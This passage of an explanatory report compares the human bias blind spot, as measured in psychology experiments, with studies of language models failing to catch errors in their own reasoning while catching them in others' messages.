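# The bias blind spot and the limits of language models detecting their own reasoning biases

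## The question and the terms it needs

The bias blind spot is the tendency of people to rate themselves as less biased than other people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show a pattern that seems similar. They often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it appears in someone else's message. It is unclear how deep the similarity goes. The question matters in practice because developers now routinely have models check their own work and that of other models.

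*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a model notices the same error in its own reasoning and in a user's message. In one school arithmetic problem, the model's working contained the line 5 × 16 = 96 (the product is 80). When a user asked the model to audit its reasoning, name any intermediate result that looked wrong, and fix it before answering, the model carried on without mentioning the 96. When the same line appeared verbatim in a user's message, the model objected to it. The comparison used problems where the model had already missed the error once. On 30 such problems, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, named the error in none when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 18 when a user's message repeated it.

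So the model could evidently multiply 5 by 16, and whether it mentioned the mistake depended on something other than arithmetic. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found the same pattern with errors as crude as 1 + 1 = 3 and noted the likeness to the human bias blind spot, though only as a "surface resemblance". That caution is sensible, because a wrong product isn't a bias and the experimenters had written the 96 into the model's reasoning themselves. Such a mistake is an injected error, while a natural error is one the model makes itself. The case leaves open whether a model can find the systematic faults in its own reasoning, and whether it would find more of them if that reasoning were presented as someone else's.

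### Models, messages and feedback

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) whenever it gets something wrong. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

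Post-training also teaches the model to take part in a chat, which is a list of messages. Each message has a role, a label that marks the text as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system (the company or developer running the service). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the model's own role "assistant". It adds that the application, not the model, sets the role label, and that developers can send in "assistant" messages that the model never generated. Most of the experiments in this field depend on these two details.

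An experimenter can plant a mistake in a conversation by writing it under the assistant label. The model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, including the labels, which are the only explicit sign of who wrote each part. In such a test, researchers call an error the model's "own" if it appears under the assistant label. The model might conceivably recognize forged text by its style, but the format doesn't distinguish it from text the model wrote.

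A model can write out intermediate steps between the question and its final answer. This report calls those steps a chain of reasoning (many papers say "chain of thought"). A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without such training answered "sugar cube" at once and then explained, line by line, how well a sugar cube fits. A reasoning model first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and settled on the coffee bean. This difference matters for self-checking because a model that writes down several candidates and drops some of them is already doing a kind of revision. In the arithmetic test above, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified the planted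 error every time. However, Chen, Su and colleagues ran only 10 to 13 trials for each arrangement, and two other reasoning models in the study missed some errors.

External feedback is information about a model's answer that comes from outside the model, such as the result of running the code, a calculator's output, or a correct solution to compare with. "Your third line is wrong" is external feedback, but "Please check your work" is not, because it contains no information about the answer. Researchers use the term intrinsic self-correction for cases where a model revises its answer without external feedback. A request to try again can act as external feedback if it is sent only after wrong answers, because it then reveals that the answer was wrong.

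### Rating, detecting, correcting

"Knowing one's own biases" involves at least three abilities, though people tend to speak of it as one. They are rating how biased one is in general, detecting that a particular answer contains an error, and correcting that error.

A person's answer to "how biased are you?" can predict very little about which errors they catch, and the same goes for a model that can write a competent paragraph on its likely biases. For example, a surveyor who values houses might admit that asking prices sway her, as they sway everyone in the trade. She may well be right about how much, but when she looks back at last month's valuations, she can't identify the ones that were too high or correct them. Her colleague wrongly thinks he is immune to asking prices, yet he finds and fixes every misplaced decimal in a report.

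Detecting an error is also distinct from correcting it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 grade-school word problems and kept the wrong solutions. Li then used one prompt to ask the model whether each solution was correct and another to ask it to verify the solution and correct any errors. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong but produced the right answer for 43, so it corrected at least 28 that it had judged correct. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 45, so it failed to fix at least 92 that it had flagged. These models are old and small, and the rates won't carry over to current ones, but the distinction is still useful. A model told to check its work can solve the problem again and get the right answer without recognising its first mistake.

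The arithmetic case has the same feature. When Llama-3.3-70B had only its own reasoning to audit, it named the planted error in none of the problems but still gave the right final answer in 70 per cent of them. That makes it a decent self-corrector if only final answers are scored, but not for anyone who needs the error on record, for example because another program has already used the 96.

Detection itself has two parts, finding the suspicious place and judging it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-120b judge whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems, and then specific proposed errors in such solutions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of sound from unsound, the model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single proposed errors. Much of the difficulty, at least on hard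 mathematics, seems to lie in finding the suspicious place.

### A slip and a bias

A slip is an isolated error, such as a wrong sum, that the same judge could recognise on checking. A bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction, so it tends to recur when the same judge looks again.

The 96 is a slip, whereas anchoring is a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Suppose a form carries the reference number 9,400 and asks how many kilometres long the Danube is. Someone who has just read 9,400 will tend to guess higher than someone whose form had the number 400. (The river is about 2,850 km long.) Their reasoning might be "It crosses half of Europe, so perhaps 4,000", which contains no step that a checker could mark as wrong. People who guess too high for other reasons write the same sentence.

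Checking again exposes the arithmetic error but not the error in the Danube estimate. A judge who recomputes 5 × 16 gets 80 instead of 96 and knows that something is wrong. When the other judge re-estimates the length of the Danube, 9,400 and the first guess are still on the page, so the second guess also comes out around 4,000 and the agreement feels like confirmation.

A little algebra shows why. Write each estimate as the true value $T$, plus a bias $b$ that is the same on every look, plus a chance error $e$ that differs from look to look:

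$$x_1 = T + b + e_1, \qquad x_2 = T + b + e_2.$$

The difference between the two looks is $e_1 - e_2$, which doesn't include the bias $b$. Comparing a judge's first look with the second therefore can't reveal $b$, and averaging a hundred looks only gives a steadier estimate of $T + b$. Finding the bias requires a source that doesn't share it, such as an atlas or a judge who never saw the number. Showing the same model its estimate under a stranger's name may not provide such a source, since the 9,400 may still be in view.

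The algebra assumes that chance errors are independent, which makes slips look easier to catch than they are. A model that rereads its own working first may copy the 96 instead of recomputing it. In the opening case, a slip survived a request to check. "Could recognise" in the definition means only that the model is able to recognise the error.

A second look can repeat the fault of the first, as a recent example shows in which a model tested a program it had written to check solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a verifier, a program that passes every valid solution of a task and fails the rest. For a task about cancelling a booking, GPT-5.6-sol wrote a verifier that required the JSON data format where the task didn't. The model then tested the verifier, but with input in a form that never triggered this requirement. The verifier later failed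 all 7 valid solutions. One mistaken assumption on one task is not yet a bias, but it survived the check for the same reason a bias does, which is that the check had the same flaw as the work it was checking.

Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which resist correction, while weaker models make shallow errors of calculation. This is close to the distinction between slips and biases. In line with the proposal, DeepSeek's chat model, the most accurate of the three, repaired the smallest share of its errors, 5 of 30. But the proposal is a reasonable guess and not much more, because with 30 errors that share could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35 per cent, a range that includes both other models' results, and because the models classified their own errors. Even if Li is right, depth is different from bias, because a deep error needn't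 lean in any one direction.

### Discrimination and strictness

If a change of wording makes a model catch more errors, it may have improved the model's discrimination, which is how well a judge separates good answers from bad, or it may only have increased the model's strictness, which is how readily a judge rejects any answer, good or bad. Four imaginary judges, each with 10 good and 10 bad answers to mark, show the difference.

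| Judge | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected | Correct verdicts out of 20 | Bad minus good rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Strict | 9 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Lenient | 7 | 1 | 16 | 6 |

The judge who rejects every answer catches all the errors but does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. The strict and lenient judges distinguish them equally well, but the strict judge rejects more answers. Someone who looked only at the bad answers would rank the judge who rejects everything first and the lenient judge well below the strict one.

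Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with people picking out faint signals, has standard measures for both quantities. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets them out, with $H$ the share of signals that the judge reports and $F$ the share of false alarms,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr),$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. Here the signal is a bad answer and a false alarm is a rejected good one. Discrimination, $d'$, comes to 1.81 for the strict judge and for the lenient one. The criterion, $c$, is −0.38 for the strict judge and +0.38 for the lenient one, a lower value meaning a readier rejection.

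Model judges can reject more correct answers even when the share of errors they catch barely changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted violation of the customer's request. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same, while the accompanying account of how carefully someone had checked the recommendation grew longer. Together, the models caught at least 99 per cent of the violations throughout, but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 per cent of the correct recommendations to 96 per cent, a change that measuring only error-catching would have missed.

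Some judges reject everything in practice, too. The booking verifier rejected all 20 invalid solutions and all 7 valid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, such verifiers accounted for 88 to 96 per cent of all wrongful rejections. A judge like this can still have high accuracy. If only one answer in 20 is valid, rejecting every answer is right 95 per cent of the time. Nie and colleagues therefore object to using accuracy as a measure when valid solutions are rare.

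Some of the earlier figures therefore look less solid. Li asked for verdicts on wrong solutions only, so GPT-3.5's 82 per cent against Claude 3 Haiku's 10 per cent may reflect a better ability to detect errors or just a greater readiness to call any solution wrong. Distinguishing the two would require verdicts on correct solutions as well. The opening case has the same gap. Every line that Chen, Su and colleagues moved into a user's message was false, and they say they didn't measure how often a model would wrongly reject a true one. A model that objects to 5 × 16 = 96 from a user has caught an error, but they leave it to a later experiment to test whether the model would have accepted 5 × 16 = 80.

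## How people rate their own bias against other people's

Psychologists found the bias blind spot in early studies that asked people to read a description of a bias, then rate how strongly they showed it themselves and how strongly somebody else did. Unlike the models in the arithmetic test, these people didn't have to find an error.

### The 2002 studies

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) first surveyed 24 Stanford students, who filled in a booklet as homework for a psychology class. The booklet described eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances (the self-serving bias) and thinking too well of attractive people (the halo effect). It used the words "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". The students rated how much they and the average American showed each one, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("strongly"). On average, they rated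 themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75, and they rated themselves lower on all eight.

Stanford students may well be less prone to some of these biases than the average American, so the next year's class of 30 compared themselves with their average classmate instead. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80 and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. However, the researchers had also changed the booklet to attribute each tendency to "some people" rather than "people", which may have made it easier to rate classmates kindly.

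The new booklet also covered three failings that are hard to overlook in oneself: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (expecting to finish a job sooner than one does). The students rated themselves as more prone to these failings (5.68) than their classmates (5.05), though the difference could easily be due to chance. In a third survey, 76 travellers waiting for flights at San Francisco airport also thought themselves less prone than the others there that day to the eight original biases, but not to the three failings.

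Pronin and colleagues then tested whether people would acknowledge a bias they had just shown once they were told about it. They had 91 Stanford students compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits: dependability, objectivity, consideration for others, snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness. Overall, 79 of the 91 rated themselves better than average. On the next page, the students read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and then estimated how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, only 19 (24 per cent) said that such measures would rate them lower than they had rated themselves. Another 63 per cent said the measures would match their own ratings, and 13 per cent said the measures would rate them higher.

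The last experiment had people judge their own bias and a particular person's side by side. Twenty pairs of strangers took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, matching 18 photographs to 18 self-descriptions. The experimenters made up the scores, telling one member of each pair that they had got 14 right and the other that they had got 6. Each person then rated the test's validity from 1 to 7. In 15 of the pairs, the person with the high score rated the test as more valid than their partner did, with averages of 4.53 and 2.13. The experimenters then described the self-serving tendency, showed everyone both scores and both validity ratings, and asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's view of the test. In those 15 pairs, people rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 out of 7 and the influence on themselves at 3.57.

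Nearly all of that gap came from the people with high scores, who rated their partners at 5.00 and themselves at 3.67. Those with low scores rated the influence on their partners and themselves about the same (3.60 and 3.40). The high scorers may have been right to see more influence on their partners, whose opinions of the test were further from the middle of the scale than their own. Nobody judged a partner who had received the same score and given the same opinion, a limitation Pronin and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether people see bias in others generally or only in those who disagree with them. Experiments in which people unknowingly judge their own arguments come closer to answering this.

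These were small samples, and all but the travellers were students at one elite university. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) therefore repeated the surveys with 45 students in Hong Kong and with 303 and 621 Americans recruited online. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications, reports a combined gap between self and others of 1.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), so the main finding replicated well. The database nevertheless lists the outcome as "mixed", because people also rated themselves 0.34 standard deviations less prone than others to obvious failings such as procrastination. The original study probably missed this difference because it asked only 30 students. The gap was still clearly larger for biases than for failings, as the theory requires.

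Chandrashekar and colleagues also replicated the denials. They gave the 621 Americans the same page about rating oneself better than average, and 109 of them (18 per cent) conceded that objective measures would rate them less favourably. A later review, *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, concludes that the blind spot begins in childhood and occurs across cultures and in high-stakes work such as medicine, investing and law.

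### A score for one person

A gap between two averages describes a group. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, wanted to know whether some people have a larger blind spot than others and what goes with it, so they built a questionnaire. They tried 27 descriptions of biases on 172 online workers and kept 14. For each bias, the respondent rates from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much") how far they show the tendency, and then how far the average American does. Subtracting the self-rating $s_i$ from the rating of the average American $a_i$, and averaging over the 14 items, gives the score:

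$$B = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{i=1}^{14}(a_i - s_i).$$

The score can range from −6 to 6, and anything above zero counts as a blind spot. The example below shows two imaginary respondents' answers to three of the items. The bandwagon effect is believing or doing something because many others do, and the ostrich effect is avoiding bad news.

| Bias | Ana, herself | Ana, average American | Gap | Ben, himself | Ben, average American | Gap |
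|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Bandwagon effect | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Ostrich effect | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3.00 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 1.33 |

Ana and Ben both score 1.33, although Ben rates himself as much more biased than Ana rates herself. Their scores match because Ben also gives other people a higher bias rating than Ana does. The score is the gap between a person's rating of others and their rating of themselves, so you can't tell from the score alone whether it comes from a low self-rating or a high rating of others.

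The questionnaire works well as a measure. People who have a large gap on one bias tend to have one on the others, and when 83 of the respondents took it again eight days later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80. Among a further 661 people, the average score was 1.48. About 85 per cent of them had a score at least marginally distinguishable from zero in the expected direction, and one person had a score reliably below zero.

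The average gap depends on who is answering and whom they compare themselves with. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) gave 653 Canadians and Americans seven each of the same descriptions, but asked about "the average survey respondent" instead of the average American. The gap appeared for all 14 biases but averaged only 0.53, about a third of what Scopelliti and colleagues had found.

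#### Advice

Scopelliti and colleagues expected people with high scores to take less advice, since someone who thinks other people are biased has a reason to discount what they say. They had 178 people estimate the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each estimate the person saw another participant's guess and could revise their own. The measure was the share of the distance to the advice that the person travelled:

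$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

$w$ is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who fully adopts it. People one standard deviation below the average blind spot score had a $w$ of 0.223, and people one standard deviation above it had 0.164. If the first guess were 10 kg and the advice 20 kg, people with smaller blind spots would end at about 12.2 kg and those with larger ones at about 11.6 kg. The effect is real but small, and both groups mostly stuck to their own guess. $w$ also measures only how far people moved, not whether they got closer to the true weight.

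#### Training

The other prediction was that a large blind spot would make people resist training. Scopelliti and colleagues tested this with the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining what people do by their character when the situation would have made almost anyone do it. Some of the 297 participants read a short article that described the error and how to avoid it, and the rest read an unrelated article about trust. All then answered nine questions designed to bring out the error. Reading the article about the error cut the number of errors by roughly 30 per cent overall, but the benefit was statistically significant only for people with blind spot scores below 2.55. The researchers concluded that a large blind spot may be a barrier to reducing bias.

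Their regression coefficients allow a less gloomy reading. Among people who had not read the relevant article, each additional point on the blind spot score was associated with about 14 per cent *fewer* errors. Among those who had read it, the score made practically no difference. It seems that training brought everyone to about the same level, and that people with large blind spots gained less because they had started out better. The experiment can't show whether they resisted the training or needed it less, because it didn't measure anyone's errors both before and after.

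### Whether the ratings are wrong

The second reading complicates the idea of a blind spot, because someone who claims to be less biased than average may be right. Ana may be an unusually careful judge, and if so, it would be unfair to call her score a blind spot.

For a group the matter is different. Let $t_1, \dots, t_n$ be the true strengths of some bias in $n$ people, with average $\bar t$. If all of them rated both themselves and the average member of the group correctly, the average gap would be

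$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar t - t_i) = \bar t - \bar t = 0.$$

If everyone in a class accurately rated their own bias and the average classmate's, the differences would average to zero, because the people who are less biased than average would cancel out those who are more biased. An average gap of 0.80 therefore means that somebody in the class is wrong. It doesn't show who, or whether they underestimate their own bias or overestimate their classmates', since either mistake produces the same gap.

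The argument holds only if the raters are typical of the people they compare themselves with. The students who rated their classmates meet that condition. The Stanford students who rated the average American don't, and Scopelliti and colleagues say their online workers weren't a representative sample either. Some of the 1.48-point gap they found could reflect a real difference between the workers and the country as a whole, though it would be odd if all of it did.

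The share of people who rate themselves less biased than average is weaker evidence of error than the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others. If four people have a bias of strength 2 and a fifth has one of strength 7, the average is 3, and four of the five are below it. So most people can think they are less biased than average without anybody being mistaken. Pronin and colleagues faced this problem when interpreting students' self-ratings, and took "average" to mean the median. At most 46 of the 91 students could then have been better than average, but 60 either stood by a better-than-average rating or thought it too modest. On that assumption, at least 14 of them were wrong, though the data don't identify which ones.

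#### Blind spots and actual bias

If people's ratings were partly accurate, those who claim the largest advantage over others should be less biased when tested. Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 people six tests of decision-making, which checked, for example, whether people keep spending on something because they have already spent money on it and whether rewording a problem changes their answer. None of the six correlated with the blind spot score. Another 101 people took a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, and those with larger blind spots did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.23). People with larger blind spots did better in the training experiment, so together these results are weak evidence either way.

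In a more direct test, Mandel and colleagues had 404 people rate themselves and the average respondent on six biases, and also do a task for each bias that brings it out. As with the Danube estimate, a single answer doesn't reveal a bias, so each task had two versions, and half of the participants got each. In the anchoring task, the average answers were about 190 in one version and 845 in the other. All six biases appeared as differences between versions. The researchers could then test whether the difference was smaller among people with a larger blind spot for that bias.

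It was smaller for the halo effect but not for the other five biases. With six tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is roughly a one in four chance of at least one positive result by luck, so the halo result is weak evidence. Mandel and colleagues report that West and colleagues found in 2012 that blind spots were generally unrelated to how biased people actually were. Using one task per bias could miss a weak link, but a strong one should have been found by now. On current evidence, a person's claim to be less biased than others is almost useless for judging how biased that person is.

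People with higher cognitive ability have slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20 in both of Mandel and colleagues' experiments. The combined score doesn't show that the two experiments differed in how these people rated themselves and others. In the larger experiment, they rated themselves as less biased and rated others about the same as everyone else did. In the smaller one, they rated themselves the same and others as more biased. As far as the researchers could tell, neither pattern reflected accurate self-knowledge. People with higher ability were actually less biased on three of the six tasks, but that didn't account for their larger blind spots.

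### Why people rate themselves lower

Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, names three causes of the bias blind spot: the weight people give to introspection, their conviction that they see the world as it is, and their wish to think well of themselves. These can operate together, and most of the experiments bear on more than one. Mandel and colleagues have since proposed a fourth, that much of the effect may come from how researchers ask the question.

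#### The introspection illusion

People who look into their own minds for signs of bias generally find none. The introspection illusion is the mistake of treating this as evidence that they are unbiased, even though bias mostly works outside awareness. *The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) illustrates it with an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson. Students watched a filmed interview with an instructor who had a foreign accent and who acted warm in one version and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant. The students were unaware that his manner had affected how they heard his accent, and some were confident that the accent had instead made them like or dislike him.

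A student who asks himself whether a man's coldness made him dislike the man's accent will find only that the accent sounded unpleasant. Because he felt no influence, he concludes that there was none. He can't consult a fellow student's feelings in the same way, so he judges her by what she did. She watched a cold man and then complained about his accent, so he notices her bias but not his own. On Pronin's account, this difference in access is only part of the explanation. People also give less weight to others' introspections than to their own, even when they hear about them, so saying "I didn't notice being influenced" reassures few people besides the speaker.

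Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, tested whether people use different evidence when judging themselves and others. Participants judged how susceptible either they or other students were to several biases, and reported how they had made the judgment. One strategy was to look in the person's mind for thoughts and motives that might underlie the bias. The other was to consider how well the description of the bias fitted the way people generally behave. Participants who judged themselves relied more on thoughts and motives, while those who judged others relied more on behaviour.

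If misplaced trust in introspection causes the blind spot, then undermining that trust should reduce it. Pronin and Kugler had students read an article called "Unaware of Our Unawareness", about how much of human behaviour is automatic. According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of study notes on Pronin's work, these students showed no blind spot. In the 2002 experiment, by contrast, students read about the bias they had just displayed, and three quarters denied it. People who are told only that a bias exists can still introspect, find no sign of it, and conclude that they are unbiased. Telling them that introspection is unreliable undermines that conclusion. However, the result concerns ratings, and students may rate themselves as more biased without making better judgments afterwards.

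Mandel and colleagues asked 404 people from a wider population about the same two strategies and did not find the crossover that Pronin and Kugler reported. People said they relied more on behaviour than on introspection, both when judging themselves (4.67 against 4.38 out of 7) and when judging others (4.80 against 4.35). They relied on behaviour slightly less when judging themselves, as the theory predicts, but the tendency to favour introspection for oneself explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in blind spots. Both studies depend on people's accounts of how they reached a judgement, and the theory being tested holds that such accounts are unreliable. The original crossover and the later failure to find it are therefore both weak evidence about whether the theory is right.

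#### Naive realism

Naive realism is the belief that one sees things as they are. Ross and others developed the idea before anyone had measured the blind spot, and the 2002 paper set out to test its implications. A person who thinks her view of a border dispute simply reflects the facts expects other reasonable people to share it. When someone disagrees, the easiest explanation is that something has distorted his view. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue that the blind spot grows out of this ordinary experience of disagreement. People regularly meet others whose opinions differ from their own, and they see this as evidence of bias in others but not in themselves.

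In the experiment with the invented test scores, pairs of people disagreed about whether a test was any good. Each person had an obvious interest in their own answer, and on average they saw more bias in the other person than in themselves. Pronin and colleagues also mention early survey results from Northern Ireland, where partisans on both sides of the Good Friday Agreement thought their opponents were more prone to bias than their own side.

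Naive realism predicts that both parties to a disagreement will accuse each other of bias, but in the experiment only the high scorers clearly did so. Scopelliti and colleagues offer their advice experiment as further support, arguing that people who believe they see objects as they are will give little weight to a stranger's guess. Overconfidence alone would produce the same behaviour. Naive realism is a plausible explanation of how people come to see opponents as biased, but it explains the survey results less well because the respondents were not disagreeing with anyone.

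#### Self-enhancement

The most obvious explanation is vanity, since bias is a fault and people like to think they have fewer faults than others. In the airport survey, researchers tried to separate this motive from the difficulty of noticing one's own biases. They had six psychology students rate 16 biases on how aware people become of having shown them and how badly they reflect on a person. The travellers rated themselves 0.53 points less biased than others on the biases that are hard to notice, but only 0.04 points less biased on those that are easy to notice. That fits the introspection illusion. But they also rated themselves 0.61 points less biased on the unflattering biases and no less biased on the harmless ones, which fits vanity just as well.

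Seven of the eight biases in the original survey were both hard to notice and unflattering, and Pronin and colleagues gave up trying to separate the two qualities statistically. Being unflattering correlated more strongly with the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others (0.70, against 0.42 for being hard to notice). The researchers suggest that the qualities overlap because people try to get rid of the unflattering faults they can see in themselves, and come to regard any that persist as common and forgivable. The faults they still find unflattering would then mostly be ones they can't see in themselves.

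Scopelliti and colleagues found a cleverer way to test whether a large blind spot comes from a general urge to feel superior or from attending to oneself and neglecting evidence about others. People tend to think they are better than average at easy things and worse than average at hard things, apparently because they consider their own performance and forget that everyone finds the easy things easy and the hard things hard. An urge to feel superior should make people with large blind spots rate themselves highly at everything, while neglecting evidence about others should make them exaggerate in both directions. In a study of 156 people, the results fit the second explanation. Those with larger blind spots rated themselves higher than the rest did at using a computer mouse and at copying and pasting text, but lower at juggling and programming. The differences were small, at about 0.13 standard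 deviations either way for each standard deviation of blind spot.

Vanity may still play some part in the blind spot. Blind spot scores had almost no correlation with narcissism or a sense of superiority, and a weak one with self-esteem (0.15). But people with larger blind spots were also somewhat more likely to claim familiarity with made-up items mixed in with real film titles, musicians and world leaders, which is a standard sign of self-enhancement. That correlation, about 0.25 in a sample of 102, was one of the larger ones Scopelliti and colleagues found for personality measures.

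#### The wording of the question

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires themselves produce part of the gap. Respondents read that, according to psychologists, people show a certain tendency, and then rate how far they and the average respondent show it. They have no reason to doubt the statement when rating the average respondent, but it doesn't tell them how to rate themselves, because a statement about people in general allows for many exceptions. A sensible person could therefore rate the average respondent higher than herself without lacking self-knowledge.

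They derive two predictions from this and confirm both. The first is that people should mostly rate others above the middle of the scale. In the larger experiment, 74 per cent did, while 50 per cent rated themselves above it. The second is that ratings of others should vary less from person to person than self-ratings.

Neither result is very informative. More people rate others above the midpoint than rate themselves there, but this nearly restates the blind spot, which all the theories predict. Self-ratings would also vary more than ratings of the average respondent if everyone rated accurately, because people differ in how biased they are, while everyone rating the average respondent is rating the same imaginary person.

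The first Stanford survey offers better support. The students also rated one of their parents, whom they judged much less biased than the average American and, on seven of the eight biases, about as biased as themselves. They seem to have applied a general statement about people less readily to someone they knew. Pronin and colleagues attribute the parent ratings to reluctance to claim an advantage over one's own family. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and Mandel and colleagues suggest asking about close friends, partners and acquaintances instead.

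Two of the older results are hard to explain by wording alone. In the airport survey, the descriptions of the easily noticed biases also began with what psychologists had claimed about "some people", but the travellers didn't rate themselves as less prone to those biases than others. In the experiment with the invented scores, people rated a particular partner rather than an imaginary average. They could see the partner's score and opinion on the page next to their own, and those given good scores still saw more bias in the partner.

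## When people judge their own reasoning as someone else's

People who see more bias in a partner's opinion than in their own may be right, because the two opinions differ. A fairer comparison keeps the material the same and changes only whose it appears to be. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) came close to this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by tricking people into judging their own arguments as a stranger's.

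The trick comes from research on choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly change a person's answer and see whether they notice. In an earlier study of moral opinions, more than half of the participants often missed the change and then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said.

### The switched argument

In the first experiment, 237 Americans recruited online solved five syllogisms, short deductive problems in which a conclusion follows from two premises. One premise was always left unstated. In a made-up example, a bakery sells rye loaves, among other breads, and none of the rye loaves is sliced. What follows about the bakery's breads? The unstated premise is that rye loaves are breads. The right answer is that some of the breads aren't sliced, and a tempting wrong answer is that none of them is. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote down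 their reasons.

They then went through the problems again. Each time, the screen displayed a reminder of their earlier answer, along with a different answer and an explanation attributed to another participant. They could then change their answer. On four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the explanation.

The remaining problem contained the switch. Suppose Carla had wrongly answered that none of the breads is sliced, because "the loaves aren't sliced". The screen now showed the correct answer, "some of the breads aren't sliced", as hers, and "none" as another participant's, with Carla's own sentence as the explanation. People who had answered correctly were shown the most common wrong answer as their own, and their correct answer and reasons as someone else's.

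Afterwards, the researchers described the trick and asked who had noticed it. Their main analysis covers 108 people who said they hadn't. Of these, 60 (56 per cent) rejected their own argument. People who had argued for a wrong answer were more likely to reject their argument (42 of 64, or 66 per cent) than people who had argued for the right one (18 of 44, or 41 per cent). The share of correct answers to the problem rose from 41 per cent to 62 per cent.

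That rise is less impressive than it looks, because people could have produced nearly all of it by rejecting whatever a stranger seemed to be telling them. The screen showed the right answer as the earlier choice of everyone who had been wrong, so Carla could become right just by keeping the answer shown as hers. If all 108 people had kept the answers shown as theirs, 64 of them (59 per cent) would have ended up right. In fact 68 did, which is 63 per cent by these counts, though the paper gives 62.

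### Discrimination as well as strictness

The gap between 66 and 41 per cent is better evidence, because blanket distrust would not produce it. Taking an argument for a wrong answer as the signal, and rejection as the report of it, the two measures from signal detection theory come to

$$d' = z(0.66) - z(0.41) = 0.41 + 0.23 = 0.64, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.41 - 0.23) = -0.09.$$

People who had merely become stricter would have rejected good and bad arguments at the same rate, and $d'$ would be zero. Strictness alone therefore can't explain the score of 0.64, but that score is modest. A judge with a $d'$ of 0.64 would pick the better of one good and one bad argument about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by guessing. With only 108 people, the true $d'$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1.

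The formula assumes that good and bad arguments vary equally in how convincing they seem. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, using 22 studies in which 993 people judged syllogisms and rated their confidence. The assumption held up well enough for researchers to use the simple formula.

To tell whether attributing arguments to a stranger helps people judge them, we need to compare the $d'$ of 0.64 for arguments that seemed to be a stranger's with the same people's $d'$ for reasoning they believed was their own. The first experiment has no $d'$ for people's own reasoning, because it includes only the arguments they found good enough to submit, and nobody knows how many bad ones they thought of and rejected.

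Trouche and colleagues dealt with this in a second experiment, with 174 new participants. In an extra first round, people gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw that answer again, wrote an argument for it, and could change it. The switch followed as before, on one problem. The extra round separated people's first hunches from what reasoning added. It also showed that people didn't improve just by seeing the same problem twice, since they averaged 2.9 correct answers out of 5 both before and after writing their arguments.

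The table gives the results for the 86 people in the analysis who missed the switch, on the problem that contained it. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| What people were doing | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reasons for their own hunch | 20% | 24% | −0.14 | 0.77 |
| Judging their own argument as a stranger's | 69% | 43% | 0.67 | −0.16 |

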